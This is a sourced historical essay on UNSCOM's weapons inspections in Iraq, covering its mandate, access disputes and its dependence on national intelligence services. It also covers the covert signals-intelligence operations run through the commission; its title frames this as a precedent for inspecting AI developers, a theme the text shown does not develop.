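# UNSCOM in Iraq: weapons inspectors who served national intelligence services, and what the case predicts for foreign inspection of AI developers

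## What was UNSCOM, and what did Iraq have to accept?

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991 to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM's inspectors worked in Iraq from June 1991 until December 1998. A year after they left, the Council replaced the commission with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

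No international agency had done this kind of work before. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), the official history of the inspections, points out that the treaty against biological weapons had no inspection system, that diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the treaty against chemical weapons, and that there was no system at all for missiles. UNSCOM worked out most of its procedures on the job, and it depended on governments for experts, aircraft and information. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also used the commission to collect intelligence for itself. The commission ended later that year.

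### The ceasefire terms

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait early in 1991. The fighting stopped in February, but the formal ceasefire came later and had conditions. The Council set them out in *Resolution 687* (1991), which it adopted on 3 April by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. The ceasefire would take effect once Iraq officially accepted the terms, which it did on 6 April.

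Iraq had to agree "unconditionally" to the destruction, removal or rendering harmless, under international supervision, of everything on the Council's weapons list. For chemical and biological arms, the list also covered stocks of agent (the poison or germ itself), components, laboratories and factories. Iraq also had to give up all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, along with their launchers, their major parts and the plants that built and repaired them. It could keep shorter-range missiles, which left it with a lawful missile industry. Because that industry's engines and guidance systems were much like the forbidden ones, someone would have to keep monitoring it.

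The nuclear terms were even stricter. Iraq had to renounce nuclear weapons and any work towards them, and hand over all material usable in a bomb to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

Iraq had fifteen days to declare what weapons it had and where they were. The inspectors would start from that declaration, but they could also name further sites, a power that later proved very important. The Security Council expected the work to be quick. It allowed 45 days for drawing up a plan and another 45 for Iraq to surrender the weapons.

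Paragraph 22 set out what Iraq stood to gain. The Council's ban on buying Iraqi goods, which in practice meant oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a fund to compensate Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed *all* the weapons-related steps. The paragraph offered nothing for partial compliance. The inspectors could only report; the Council made the decision, and any of its five permanent members could veto it. The embargo on sales *to* Iraq fell under a looser test. The Council would review it every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", and food and medicine were exempt or nearly so. The Council also undertook to review the arms embargo regularly, except where it covered the forbidden weapons.

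So from the beginning, technical judgements about warheads and fermenters also affected whether Iraq could sell its oil freely. The Council offered some relief in 1991, when it authorised Iraq to sell oil to pay for humanitarian supplies, but Iraq did not take up the offer. In 1995 the Council made a new offer of limited sales under UN control, which Iraq accepted in 1996.

### Access and monitoring

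Resolution 687 had little to say about how inspections would run. The UN and Iraq's foreign minister settled that in an exchange of letters in May 1991. The rights that Iraq granted fill most of a page in UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission*, the commission's official account of itself. Inspectors could:

- travel anywhere in Iraq without notice and enter any site, "above or below ground";
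- copy any relevant record and interview people;
- take samples and send them abroad for analysis;
- photograph from the ground or the air;
- install monitoring equipment, and communicate freely by radio and satellite.

Within weeks, in late June 1991, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors from intercepting vehicles carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. The UN Security Council responded on 15 August by unanimously adopting *Resolution 707* (1991). It condemned Iraq's violations and demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any area, facility, record or vehicle the inspectors wished to see. Iraq also had to let them fly aeroplanes and helicopters throughout the country, stop hiding or moving material, and hand over a "full, final and complete disclosure" of its programmes. It had to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in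 medicine, farming and industry.

The Council did not exempt ministries, barracks or palaces from inspection. Iraq never accepted this in practice, and the UN made some concessions. In June 1996 UNSCOM agreed to special procedures for "sensitive sites", places where Iraq claimed that national security or sovereignty justified restricting inspectors' access. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated separate rules for eight presidential sites.

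In Resolution 715, of 11 October 1991, the Security Council approved plans for long-term monitoring of Iraq's civilian and military industry. Monitoring was needed because Iraq would still know how to build weapons plants after the existing ones were destroyed, and it could convert factories that made vaccines or pesticides to make weapons. The plans required Iraq to report regularly on any site or equipment with a possible weapons use and allowed inspectors to visit at any time. Iraq called the plans unlawful and did not accept them until November 1993.

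Ira Jacobs, a Canadian scientist who took part in several of the biological inspections, including as chief inspector, described the resulting system in *UNSCOM* (1999), shortly after monitoring stopped. The commission installed more than a hundred remote-controlled video cameras at factories that could be used for weapons, 24 of them at biological plants. The cameras recorded each site's normal routine so that inspectors could spot departures from it. Teams living in Baghdad visited the same sites, surveyed them by helicopter and kept an inventory of important equipment. From 1996, Iraq and its suppliers also had to notify the UN of imports that could serve a weapons programme.

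### How the commission worked

UNSCOM handled the chemical, biological and missile work. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections but relied on UNSCOM for logistics, and only UNSCOM had the right to name undeclared sites for the agency to visit. According to an earlier edition of UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission*, the IAEA had carried out thirty of the 188 inspection missions up to April 1997. By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had sent more than 250 missions.

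The commission itself had 21 members, each from a different country, who met about twice a year. The executive chairman ran UNSCOM day to day and reported to the Security Council. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, held the post from 1991 to 1997, followed by Richard Butler, an Australian, from 1 July 1997 to 30 June 1999. The first deputy chairman, Robert Gallucci, and a later one, Charles Duelfer, were both American. Duelfer looked after what remained of UNSCOM in the second half of 1999.

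UNSCOM's inspectors first had to assess what Iraq possessed, then destroy it or watch Iraq destroy it, and then monitor Iraq's industry so that the weapons programmes did not return. These stages overlapped for years because Iraq kept revising its declarations, and the inspectors had to repeat their assessment after each revision.

For a typical search, experts from several countries gathered in Bahrain, trained together for a few days to a week, and flew to Baghdad. They usually didn't tell their Iraqi escorts which site they meant to inspect until they reached it. Most inspectors took part in only one or two missions, but a smaller core returned repeatedly.

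Most of these people came on *secondment*, meaning that a government lent them to UNSCOM and kept paying their salaries. UNSCOM covered their travel and daily expenses. In 1998 its New York office had just over sixty staff, and by UNMOVIC's count governments had lent more than forty of them. Many of the inspectors came from national defence laboratories. While on loan they took orders from UNSCOM's executive chairman, but their long-term careers were at the institutions that had sent them.

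*Signals intelligence* is information obtained by intercepting electronic transmissions, such as radio conversations, telephone calls and radar emissions. The disclosures of early 1999 were about signals intelligence that the United States had gathered through UNSCOM, some of it without the commission's knowledge.

### What the inspectors achieved

UNSCOM (1998) reports that by March of that year it had supervised the destruction of, among other things, 48 operational long-range missiles, 30 chemical warheads for missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions (some filled, some empty), 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making it.

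The biological programme is perhaps the better measure of what inspection could do, because Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no such programme. That August it admitted to research "for defensive military purposes". It admitted to an offensive programme only in July 1995, after UNSCOM had gathered evidence that Iraq could not otherwise explain, and it still denied having put germs into weapons. The next month General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration, admitted that it had made biological weapons, and led inspectors to a large store of documents on a chicken farm. In May and June 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam, the main production plant.

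UNSCOM could not certify that no banned weapons remained. In the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many undeclared weapons on its own, in breach of Resolution 687, and did not admit this until March 1992. The inspectors then had to work out what had existed, and whether all of it was gone, from fragments, interviews and incomplete records. They were still trying when Butler withdrew them on 16 December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began bombing Iraq.

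After the 2003 invasion, the United States sent a team called the Iraq Survey Group to search the occupied country. The group concluded that Iraq had given up its banned weapons in 1991 and had no stockpiles (RFE/RL, *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded*, 2004). Charles Duelfer, the former UNSCOM deputy, led the group in its final phase and presented the results to the US Senate. In its report to the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), then the head of American intelligence, the group said that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and that there was no credible sign it made chemical munitions again. The searchers found a small number of old, abandoned ones (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004).

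Duelfer's team could not examine every Iraqi ammunition dump, so the finding rests partly on searches of the sites it judged most likely, and on documents and interviews. No later discovery is known to have overturned it. The team also concluded that Saddam Hussein never stopped intending to restart chemical weapons work once sanctions ended, and that by 2003 Iraq could probably have produced mustard gas in quantity within three to six months. Missiles are a partial exception to the general picture, because UNMOVIC found that Iraq resumed forbidden missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country.

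If the Iraq Survey Group was right, Iraq's chemical stockpile had been gone for seven years by December 1998, when UNSCOM was still trying to account for it.

### Chronology

Most of these dates come from the United Nations' official chronology and from UNMOVIC. The March 2003 ultimatum is in RFE/RL's *Iraq Report* (2003).

- **3 April 1991:** The Security Council adopts Resolution 687; Iraq accepts it three days later.
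- **9 June 1991:** UNSCOM begins its first inspection, for chemical weapons.
- **15 August and 11 October 1991:** The Council adopts Resolutions 707 (access) and 715 (monitoring).
- **8 August 1995:** Hussein Kamel leaves Iraq for Jordan.
- **29 October 1997:** Iraq demands that UNSCOM's American staff leave the country.
- **23 February 1998:** Kofi Annan and Iraq sign a memorandum on access, including to eight presidential sites.
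- **31 October 1998:** Iraq ends its cooperation with UNSCOM.
- **16 December 1998:** Butler withdraws the inspectors; American and British bombing begins.
- **January 1999:** American newspapers report that the United States spied on Iraq through UNSCOM.
- **17 December 1999:** The Council replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.
- **November 2002:** UN inspections resume, under UNMOVIC.
- **March 2003:** President George W. Bush gives Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave; UN inspectors withdraw and the invasion begins.

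## Why did a UN body come to depend on national intelligence services?

Nobody set UNSCOM up to do intelligence work. Rolf Ekéus, its first chairman, believed he had taken on a technical job. He thought Iraq would give up its weapons so that it could sell oil again, and experts would check its list of weapons and watch them being destroyed. In an oral history interview, Ekéus (1998) said he had expected this to take six months. He was also in a hurry. In a later interview, Ekéus (2000) said he reckoned the embargo cost Iraq $30 million a day, and he did not want even two days' delay on his conscience.

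One of Ekéus's first acts was to write to governments with advanced weapons knowledge, Iraq's neighbours and countries once friendly to Iraq, asking what they knew. Only the United States answered in the first round, Ekéus (1998) said in an interview. Others followed once UNSCOM had shown that it could keep information secret, but in the early years most of them sent material presented to steer the inspectors in a certain direction.

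### The confrontations of 1991 and 1992

The chase after the calutrons in June 1991 began with a satellite photograph. David Kay, an American political scientist on the IAEA's staff, led the inspectors in the field and told the story in *Interview with David Kay* (2000). Just before the agency's first team arrived, American photo interpreters noticed Iraqis burying large objects beside the main nuclear research site and took it for a clean-up after the bombing. The team found nothing, and as it left, the Iraqis dug the objects up again. One interpreter happened to remember the same odd shapes from another site he had studied during the war.

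Washington passed on the tip but would not let Kay's team show the Iraqis the pictures, so Iraqi officials could reply that they didn't know what the inspectors were talking about. Kay understood, secondhand, that President George Bush had made the decision to withhold the pictures himself. The IAEA's custom of announcing each visit a day or two ahead gave the Iraqis time to keep moving the equipment. After a week, Kay, whose team was by then down to five or six people, told his escorts only that he was driving "toward" a base they already knew. He then made a U-turn across the highway to the gate of another base. The commander refused him entry but let three inspectors climb a water tower, and from there they saw trucks leaving at the back. Their colleagues caught up with a convoy of more than 85 vehicles and photographed the calutrons.

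American intelligence had sent the team to the right gate but had wrongly assured Kay that the base had no rear exit. He concluded that much of what the agencies "knew" about Iraq was wrong, and that inspectors and analysts needed to keep correcting each other. The find was large. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay estimated that the whole effort was worth perhaps $5–10 billion and that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

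In September 1991 defectors told UNSCOM where in central Baghdad Iraq kept its nuclear papers. Ekéus and Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, hesitated because they thought a raid would be dangerous. Ekéus decided to go ahead, and Kay's team found records of the bomb design and of the uranium work. The Iraqis seized some of the papers and refused to let the team leave with the rest, so the inspectors spent four days in the car park. Iraq gave way after the president of the Security Council issued a statement threatening enforcement. In Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary, Kay recalled that when he briefed the Council afterwards, the first two states to support him were Cuba and Yemen, neither of which had voted for Resolution 687.

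The stand-off also led to an early accusation of spying. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, called Kay a CIA agent after Kay's inspectors had reported their findings to the US State Department by satellite telephone.

The next big confrontation, in July 1992, went differently. UNSCOM had reliable information that Iraq kept weapons archives at the Ministry of Agriculture, but when a team arrived there, the Iraqis shut it out. By the United Nations chronology, the Security Council's president declared the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" of Resolution 687 on the first day. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who was there, was therefore not quite right when he told Frontline that the inspectors appealed to the Council and got silence. But nobody enforced the Council president's statement. The crowds outside grew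 daily and pelted the inspectors' cars, and after a man tried to stab an inspector through a window, the team withdrew. When inspectors finally got into the building, they found evidence consistent with Iraq having removed things in the meantime.

Frontline treats this failure as the moment when UNSCOM decided to behave more like an intelligence agency, but some of that work had begun earlier. Ritter had joined in 1991 to interpret aerial photographs, and by April 1992 Iraq was already demanding an end to the surveillance flights. The ministry affair probably left the inspectors less able to rely on the Council. The threat of force remained, and in January 1993 American, British and French aircraft bombed southern Iraq in a dispute partly about UNSCOM's right to fly there. But a team stuck at a gate could no longer assume that the Council would get it opened, so it became more important to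 know exactly where to look and to arrive before the Iraqis had emptied the place.

### The U-2 and the shortage of experts

UNSCOM's main source of pictures was a U-2, the high-altitude plane that the United States had built to spy on the Soviet Union. The Americans lent it, maintained it and supplied the pilot. Formally, the pilot served under UNSCOM's command. Ekéus thought this mattered a good deal, because Iraq might have hanged an American pilot as a spy if he had been shot down on a national mission. The plane flew from Saudi Arabia once or twice a week. About two days before each flight, UNSCOM told Iraq when the plane would come and where it would enter and leave Iraqi airspace, but not what it would photograph.

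Iraq had to acknowledge notice of each flight. When it occasionally refused, the United States would not send the plane without fighter cover. That left a choice between mounting a large military operation and letting Iraq stop the flights by not acknowledging them. UNSCOM picked the targets, but the plane could fly only on terms that its owner, the United States, accepted.

The photographs showed things like new ventilation on a factory roof, heavy traffic at a quiet site, or a double fence around a supposed chicken-feed plant. UNSCOM would then send a helicopter for a closer look. Ekéus estimated that the activity turned out to be innocent nine times in ten.

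UNSCOM needed people to interpret U-2 photographs, and the UN employed no one who could. Ritter joked to Frontline about telephoning the "United Nations photographic interpretation center", which did not exist. Professional interpreters of U-2 photographs work for civilian or military intelligence organisations, so UNSCOM borrowed interpreters from governments. It also received analysis from the CIA.

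Weapons expertise was nearly as scarce. The IAEA's own staff knew about reactors and nuclear material, but very few had ever worked on a weapon. Nuclear weapons designers come from states that have the weapons, and China declined to lend any, though it had a member on the commission. Ekéus jokingly asked some undeclared nuclear states for help, and they said they had no such experts. Six or seven countries supplied almost all the biologists. For missile experts, he relied on the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany. He included Germany because the East German army had owned Scuds, the Soviet missiles on which Iraq had based its own. He would have liked a wider spread of nationalities, but he put expertise first.

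Before anyone planned a covert operation, UNSCOM already drew its most important staff from a handful of governments, several of which had fought Iraq in 1991.

### British and Israeli help

Britain supported UNSCOM under the code name Operation Rockingham, which it mentioned publicly in a defence paper as early as 1991. The work centred on a small cell in the Defence Intelligence Staff, the British military's analysts. The Butler Review, a British inquiry that reported in 2004, found that the cell briefed some of the inspectors, helped choose British experts for the teams, and processed information from the inspections. The cell also kept an officer in Bahrain, where inspection teams assembled, to arrange briefings and debriefings for each mission. Ritter later accused Rockingham of picking out evidence that made Iraq look guilty. The cell's founder, John Morrison, denied this outright,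 and the Butler Review's account does not support Ritter either.

According to Kay, UNSCOM had its own building at the Bahrain airport, but the intelligence services thought it insecure and would say nothing useful there, so they briefed inspectors at a separate American and British facility. Kay took his whole team in, including a Russian whom he knew to be a KGB officer. After some missions he returned, on Ekéus's orders, to report what he had seen. The analysts had little to go on except photographs, intercepted messages and defectors, so hearing from inspectors where they had gone wrong would improve their next tips.

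The practice was sensible, and it meant that UN inspection findings routinely went to national intelligence services with the chairman's consent. In later arguments about "spying through UNSCOM", people often confuse this authorised sharing with collection that the commission knew nothing about.

Kay and his colleagues disliked relying on two countries and tried to recruit others. France gave a little, Germany helped with missiles and a few nuclear matters, and the Russians told them nothing systematic. Ritter was unhappy with the CIA's reading of the U-2 photographs, so he took them to Israel with Ekéus's permission. The *Washington Post* reporter Barton Gellman explained on Frontline that Ritter would ask the Israelis about a building in the pictures, and they might be able to tell him who worked there or what cargo had gone in. In return, Israel got to see American pictures of Iraq, which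 had fired missiles at it in 1991.

In late 1995, divers acting on an Israeli tip recovered from the Tigris dozens of Russian-made gyroscopes, guidance parts for long-range missiles. Some officials in Washington approved of UNSCOM's exchange with Israel, but others resented losing control over what UNSCOM learned. The United States had been UNSCOM's first supplier of intelligence, and it treated Israel, the second, as a rival. When Ritter tried to track another shipment of gyroscopes from Jordan into Iraq, the CIA confiscated it. The FBI eventually investigated whether he had spied for Israel.

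### Hussein Kamel's defection

When General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan in August 1995, inspectors learned how much they had missed. Documents that came to light after he defected added details of Iraq's work on a nuclear warhead. But his role can be overstated. Frontline presents the germ-weapons plant at Al-Hakam as his revelation, although Iraq had already admitted to an offensive biological programme, and Ekéus insisted that inspectors had done most of the work. Ekéus estimated that Iraq had originally declared a quarter of its missile programme, well over half of its chemical weapons, and nothing of its biological and nuclear programmes.

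Kamel also said that Iraq's leaders had ordered the concealment from the beginning. The inspectors knew before his defection that Iraq lied, but they did not understand until 1995 that it had an extraordinary system for hiding things, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner 1999) in the *New York Times*. The Special Security Organization (SSO), which guarded Saddam Hussein and which Kamel had commanded, ran that system.

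UNSCOM had been looking for weapons and factories, but from 1996 it also studied the people who moved them, who were the president's bodyguards. In a campaign Ritter called "Shake the Tree", his team would arrive unannounced, a U-2 would photograph whatever moved, and other inspectors would listen to Iraqi radio traffic on equipment from the CIA. Chemists and missile engineers had no training for this work.

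### Recruiting an inspection team

Jacobs, the former chief inspector, described how UNSCOM recruited inspectors. Its permanent staff in New York set a mission's objectives and worked out what skills it needed. For one large pharmaceutical plant, Jacobs needed experts in plant design and drug formulation, translators, and somebody who could search banks of computer files quickly. UNSCOM then sent a formal request to the UN missions of friendly countries, which passed it to their foreign ministries, and the ministries found the people. UNSCOM rarely asked for anyone by name except the chief inspector and the deputy.

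When the team introduced itself, some members, typically the technicians, translators and logistics people, did not say where they worked, and Jacobs did not press them. He quoted an UNSCOM official as saying, "It's not what agency they are from that's important to us".

Ritter told Frontline that he relied on a team of paramilitary planners from the CIA's covert action branch, led by a man he called "Moe Dobbs". By his account, they could plot coups and also knew how to plan an operation in hostile territory. They helped design inspections and get intelligence to the inspectors in a form they could use. Ritter said that Ekéus knew who they were and that the two of them did not discuss it.

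Ritter was by then in open conflict with his own government. Jacobs repeats the claim that CIA paramilitaries served on biological and chemical teams, but he also attributes it to Ritter, so his account is not independent confirmation. Jacobs adds that statements by the US State Department and other former UNSCOM officials pointed to intelligence services placing their own people on teams.

UNSCOM had rules against divided loyalty. Every inspector signed an undertaking to report only to the chairman and to take no instructions from a government, and a government that wanted information had to ask the chairman for it. In February 1998, before the press disclosures, Ekéus was fairly relaxed about infiltrators. He argued that they stand out, because nobody becomes a real chemical weapons expert without spending a career in science. That is a good test for chemists, but it doesn't help identify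 an infiltrator working as a translator or communications technician, and most of Jacobs's silent colleagues held jobs of that kind. Ekéus also conceded that he had "almost total control" over recruitment only at the start, when he knew most candidates personally.

His strictest precautions were meant to keep anyone from warning the Iraqis about an inspection. Team members did not learn which site they would inspect until they reached its door, but they could still report to Washington or London afterwards.

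### Could UNSCOM have done without it?

Jacobs thought UNSCOM could not disarm Iraq against its will unless it worked as an intelligence organisation. He took the Canadian military's definition of intelligence (directing a search, collecting information, processing it and passing it to those who need it) and showed that UNSCOM did all four, from sampling dust in laboratories to reporting to the Security Council. He found it hard to see why people objected to intelligence officers on the teams when so many of the necessary skills existed only in their profession. He wanted the UN to admit publicly that it had created an intelligence organisation. When Frontline asked Ekéus whether he had run an international intelligence operation, he preferred to call it "information gathering".

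Kay agreed with much of this. He told Frontline that he did not think he would ever have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence, and he blamed Iraq for making them necessary by failing to declare its weapons. But he also called the arrangement "a bargain with the devil", because "spies spy". He said that the longer the cooperation lasted, the more the agencies would feel they had to use UNSCOM's access for their own missions, often for quite legitimate reasons.

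Jacobs makes a strong case that UNSCOM needed the *methods* of intelligence, while Kay worries about who supplies them. An international body with its own interpreters and linguists would meet the need Jacobs describes and remove much of the force of Kay's objection. In 1991 the UN had no such staff and no time to train them. It also could not easily dilute American influence by spreading the work among more governments. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's centre on weapons proliferation, told Weiner that secret information open to all member states "won't work", and that letting in the French, Chinese and Russians "would kill it". Better intelligence meant that fewer members of the Security Council could see where it came from or check what else its suppliers were doing.

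Some of the dependence was probably avoidable. Jacobs thought UNSCOM could conceivably have bought satellite images commercially, and Kay noted that by 2000 anyone could. Inspectors also got good evidence from ordinary detective work. Ekéus became sure that Al-Hakam was a germ-weapons plant when Iraq produced drawings of a building's walls, floor and ceiling but claimed to have lost the part showing the ventilation system, the most revealing part of such a plant. Iraq had also imported costly air filters, which officials said farmers needed because of the smell of cows.

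The case that inspectors could not have managed without intelligence services is much stronger for the photographs of 1991 than for the covert operators who came later. Kay judged that inspectors had learned nearly all they would ever learn about the nuclear programme by the middle of 1992, when outside help consisted mainly of tips, photographs and borrowed scientists. On Ritter's account, the paramilitary planners and the listening equipment came later, in the hunt for what Iraq was still hiding. The chemical stockpile was probably gone by then, but nobody at UNSCOM could have known that, and the gyroscopes found in the Tigris gave them good reason to keep looking.

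## What was intercepted, by whom, and who knew?

Three operations collected signals intelligence through UNSCOM. In 1996 and 1997, with Ekéus's approval, inspectors on Ritter's teams used portable scanners to record Iraqi radio traffic in their hunt for hidden weapons. From March 1998, automated boxes under American control relayed similar traffic to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence. From 1996, American technicians also reportedly hid antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, without telling the commission.

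The evidence is better for some of these operations than for others, and evidence about one is easily misused to defend or condemn another. In January 1999 US officials confirmed the scanners and the boxes. Most of them withheld their names, but they were presenting the administration's case, so this can fairly be called an official admission. The story of the hidden antennas rests on officials and documents that the *Washington Post* did not identify, and the White House would not discuss it. Some well-known details come only from Ritter, who had been close to the work but had resigned in August 1998, angry with Washington and under investigation by the FBI.

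In the *Washington Post* of 8 January 1999, Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman gave the fullest account of the scanners and the boxes. Klevnas copied their account to a discussion list about sanctions on Iraq, in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarised the newspaper's later report on the antennas.

| | Portable scanners | Automated boxes | Camera relays |
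|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | 1996–1997 | From March 1998, probably until December 1998 | From 1996, for about three years |
| **Equipment** | Commercial scanners and digital recorders | Unattended monitors with a satellite link | Antennas hidden in the relays for UNSCOM's cameras |
| **Target** | Coded radio traffic of the SSO and other units close to Saddam Hussein | The same units, on frequencies that interested the NSA | Microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops |
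| **Who approved** | Ekéus | The US government, which said UNSCOM had asked for help; Butler denied handing over control | The US government; UNSCOM reportedly did not know |
| **Who decoded** | Israel, Britain and the United States | The NSA | Presumably US intelligence |
| **Who saw the results** | UNSCOM and the governments that did the decoding | The United States; Butler and Duelfer received extracts | The United States |
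| **Evidence** | US officials admitted it | US officials admitted it | Unnamed officials and documents |

### The portable scanners

The idea came from Ritter, who asked Israeli intelligence in 1995, while working for UNSCOM, for commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekéus approved what UNSCOM called "special collection missions" in 1996. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), one of the first two press reports, dated their start to February of that year.

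Accounts differ on who supplied the equipment. Lippman and Gellman, like *Time*, traced it to Israel, while Lynch and Frontline named the United States. The equipment was ordinary commercial goods, so both countries may have supplied some of it.

The inspectors carried the scanners in backpacks. They identified the frequencies Iraqi security units used, recorded the traffic, and sent the recordings by courier to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States, who decoded and translated them. The targets included the SSO, the Special Republican Guard (the troops who protected the president) and the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors.

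Some of the recordings caught Iraqi officials warning weapons sites that inspectors were on their way and telling them to hide things, which was the kind of evidence UNSCOM wanted. The inspectors could not act on these warnings, because they learned what the Iraqis had said only after someone abroad had decoded it, but they used the transcripts to understand how the concealment worked. In Lynch's slightly different account, inspectors at their Baghdad headquarters listened to radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies. Both accounts could be true if the inspectors could hear the signals live but could not understand the coded ones.

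Most of what they collected was useless. Lynch's second article, *US Spying Goals in Iraq Called Difficult* (1999), reported that the scanners picked up everything from car radios to officers chatting, and that the relevant conversations were coded and elliptical. British analysts had to go through thousands of hours of Arabic, and *Time*'s sources estimated that 99 per cent of it was worthless.

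Both Ekéus and Ritter insisted that the UN ran this operation. "Was it run by the US?" Ritter said to Lynch. "Hell, no." US officials did not dispute this. The scanners are therefore a poor example of a government secretly using UNSCOM, because the chairman had approved them and they served an inspection purpose.

Ritter said that when his team came across information about Saddam Hussein's personal safety, "we would dump it". But that rule bound only UNSCOM. By the time his team read a transcript, analysts in at least one foreign capital had the whole recording, and they still had whatever UNSCOM threw away. That mattered because the United States openly wanted Saddam overthrown.

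### Why the scanners and boxes were hard to keep within the mandate

The Security Council had told UNSCOM to find weapons, not to study how Iraq protected its president. But the units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and officials told Lippman and Gellman that these units used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone listening for an order to move documents had to record everything on the frequency and decode it all before they could separate that order from messages about Saddam's movements.

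Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, reported that Ekéus said he had realised the hunt for concealed weapons could lead to accusations of spying on Saddam Hussein. Ekéus also said that in early 1997 he briefed members of the Security Council on the possibility that tracking weapons would produce information useful for tracking the president. If so, those members had been warned of the problem in general terms, but he may not have told them about the scanners or who was decoding the recordings.

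US officials answered the charge of spying by saying that they had set out to help UNSCOM find weapons and that whatever else they learned was a bonus. An exasperated White House aide told *Time*, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq." A senior intelligence official asked the magazine whether he and his colleagues were supposed to put their fingers in their ears.

This is a reasonable defence of the scanners. No technique available to Ritter's team would have recorded communications about hiding weapons without also recording those about guarding the president, and analysts can hardly be blamed for understanding what they translate. The defence gets weaker when the government that benefits from the extra intelligence also decides what to record, as it did after March 1998, because nobody outside that government can then tell whether it is still choosing frequencies to help the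 inspectors.

### The automated boxes

In March 1998 the United States took over the monitoring and replaced the portable scanners with fixed, automated equipment. The equipment monitored Iraqi frequencies that interested the NSA, skipped others, and relayed the traffic by satellite to the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. *Time* reported that monitors were disguised as harmless objects and that NSA supercomputers searched the conversations for key words.

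In *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), a former NSA officer explains why such equipment was attractive. A satellite thousands of miles up collects signals from an enormous area, which somebody then has to sort, and it may miss weak ones. A receiver on the ground avoids both problems, but somebody has to get it into the country. The UN's inspectors were among the very few foreigners who could travel around Iraq with electronic equipment.

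The people involved gave several reasons for the takeover:

- US officials said that Ekéus and then Butler had feared for inspectors' lives if the Iraqis found the portable scanners on them.
- *Time*'s sources said that the British were tired of working through the recordings.
- Ritter said that Washington pressed Britain and Israel to drop out so that it could have all the intelligence to itself.
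- Ritter also said, to Vest and Madsen, that Britain withdrew its people because the Americans would not explain "how the data was going to be used".

All of these explanations could be partly true. The danger to inspectors was real, but it explains only why UNSCOM would want a machine to do the recording. It does not explain why only the NSA received the results, since an unattended device could have supplied Britain and Israel too. Ritter's explanation fits that outcome better than the official one does, though he is the only source for the pressure he describes.

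Accounts differ on how the boxes got into Iraq. According to The Tribune's *USA eavesdropped on 'Saddam for 3 years'*, a summary of the American coverage, the *New York Times* reported that a single American spy entered Iraq posing as an inspector and left one device behind. *Time* credited the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, and mentioned one operative near the start of its article but several "agents" later. Vest and Madsen, who collected such discrepancies, noted that the *Wall Street Journal* had referred to one NSA device. The *New York Times* and *Time* both reported that the United States used an inspection team as cover for an intelligence officer, but neither account establishes whether Butler knew who that person was.

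#### What UNSCOM got back

Washington specified that only Butler and Duelfer could see the intercepted material. It passed them what it considered relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest, including anything that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government. US officials told Lippman and Gellman that what they kept had proved to be of little value for that. (Whether anyone used it for bombing or a coup is a separate question.)

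Israel's decoding service, Unit 8200, had earlier given UNSCOM complete transcripts. The NSA returned only "tear line" versions, the parts of a secret report that an agency is willing to share with outsiders. Some UNSCOM officials also suspected the NSA of decoding slowly on purpose to hide how good its coverage was.

US officials said they gave UNSCOM everything relevant. UNSCOM could not check this, because Washington controlled the whole flow of data. At one point UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters at Fort Meade and inspect the raw material. The visit suggests Washington wanted to keep UNSCOM's trust. But the UNSCOM officials could examine only what the NSA showed them, and they had no record of their own to compare it with.

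Ritter made a stronger accusation. He told Lynch that by the time he resigned, the United States had not given the UN operation a single briefing on what it was collecting, and said it "is not feeding any of it back". US officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, citing his marriage to a Russian and their fear that the Justice Department's inquiry into his dealings with Israel would give Iraq material for propaganda. The officials' version is more convincing. Ritter could truthfully say he had received nothing, but he was not in a position to know what Butler and Duelfer had received.

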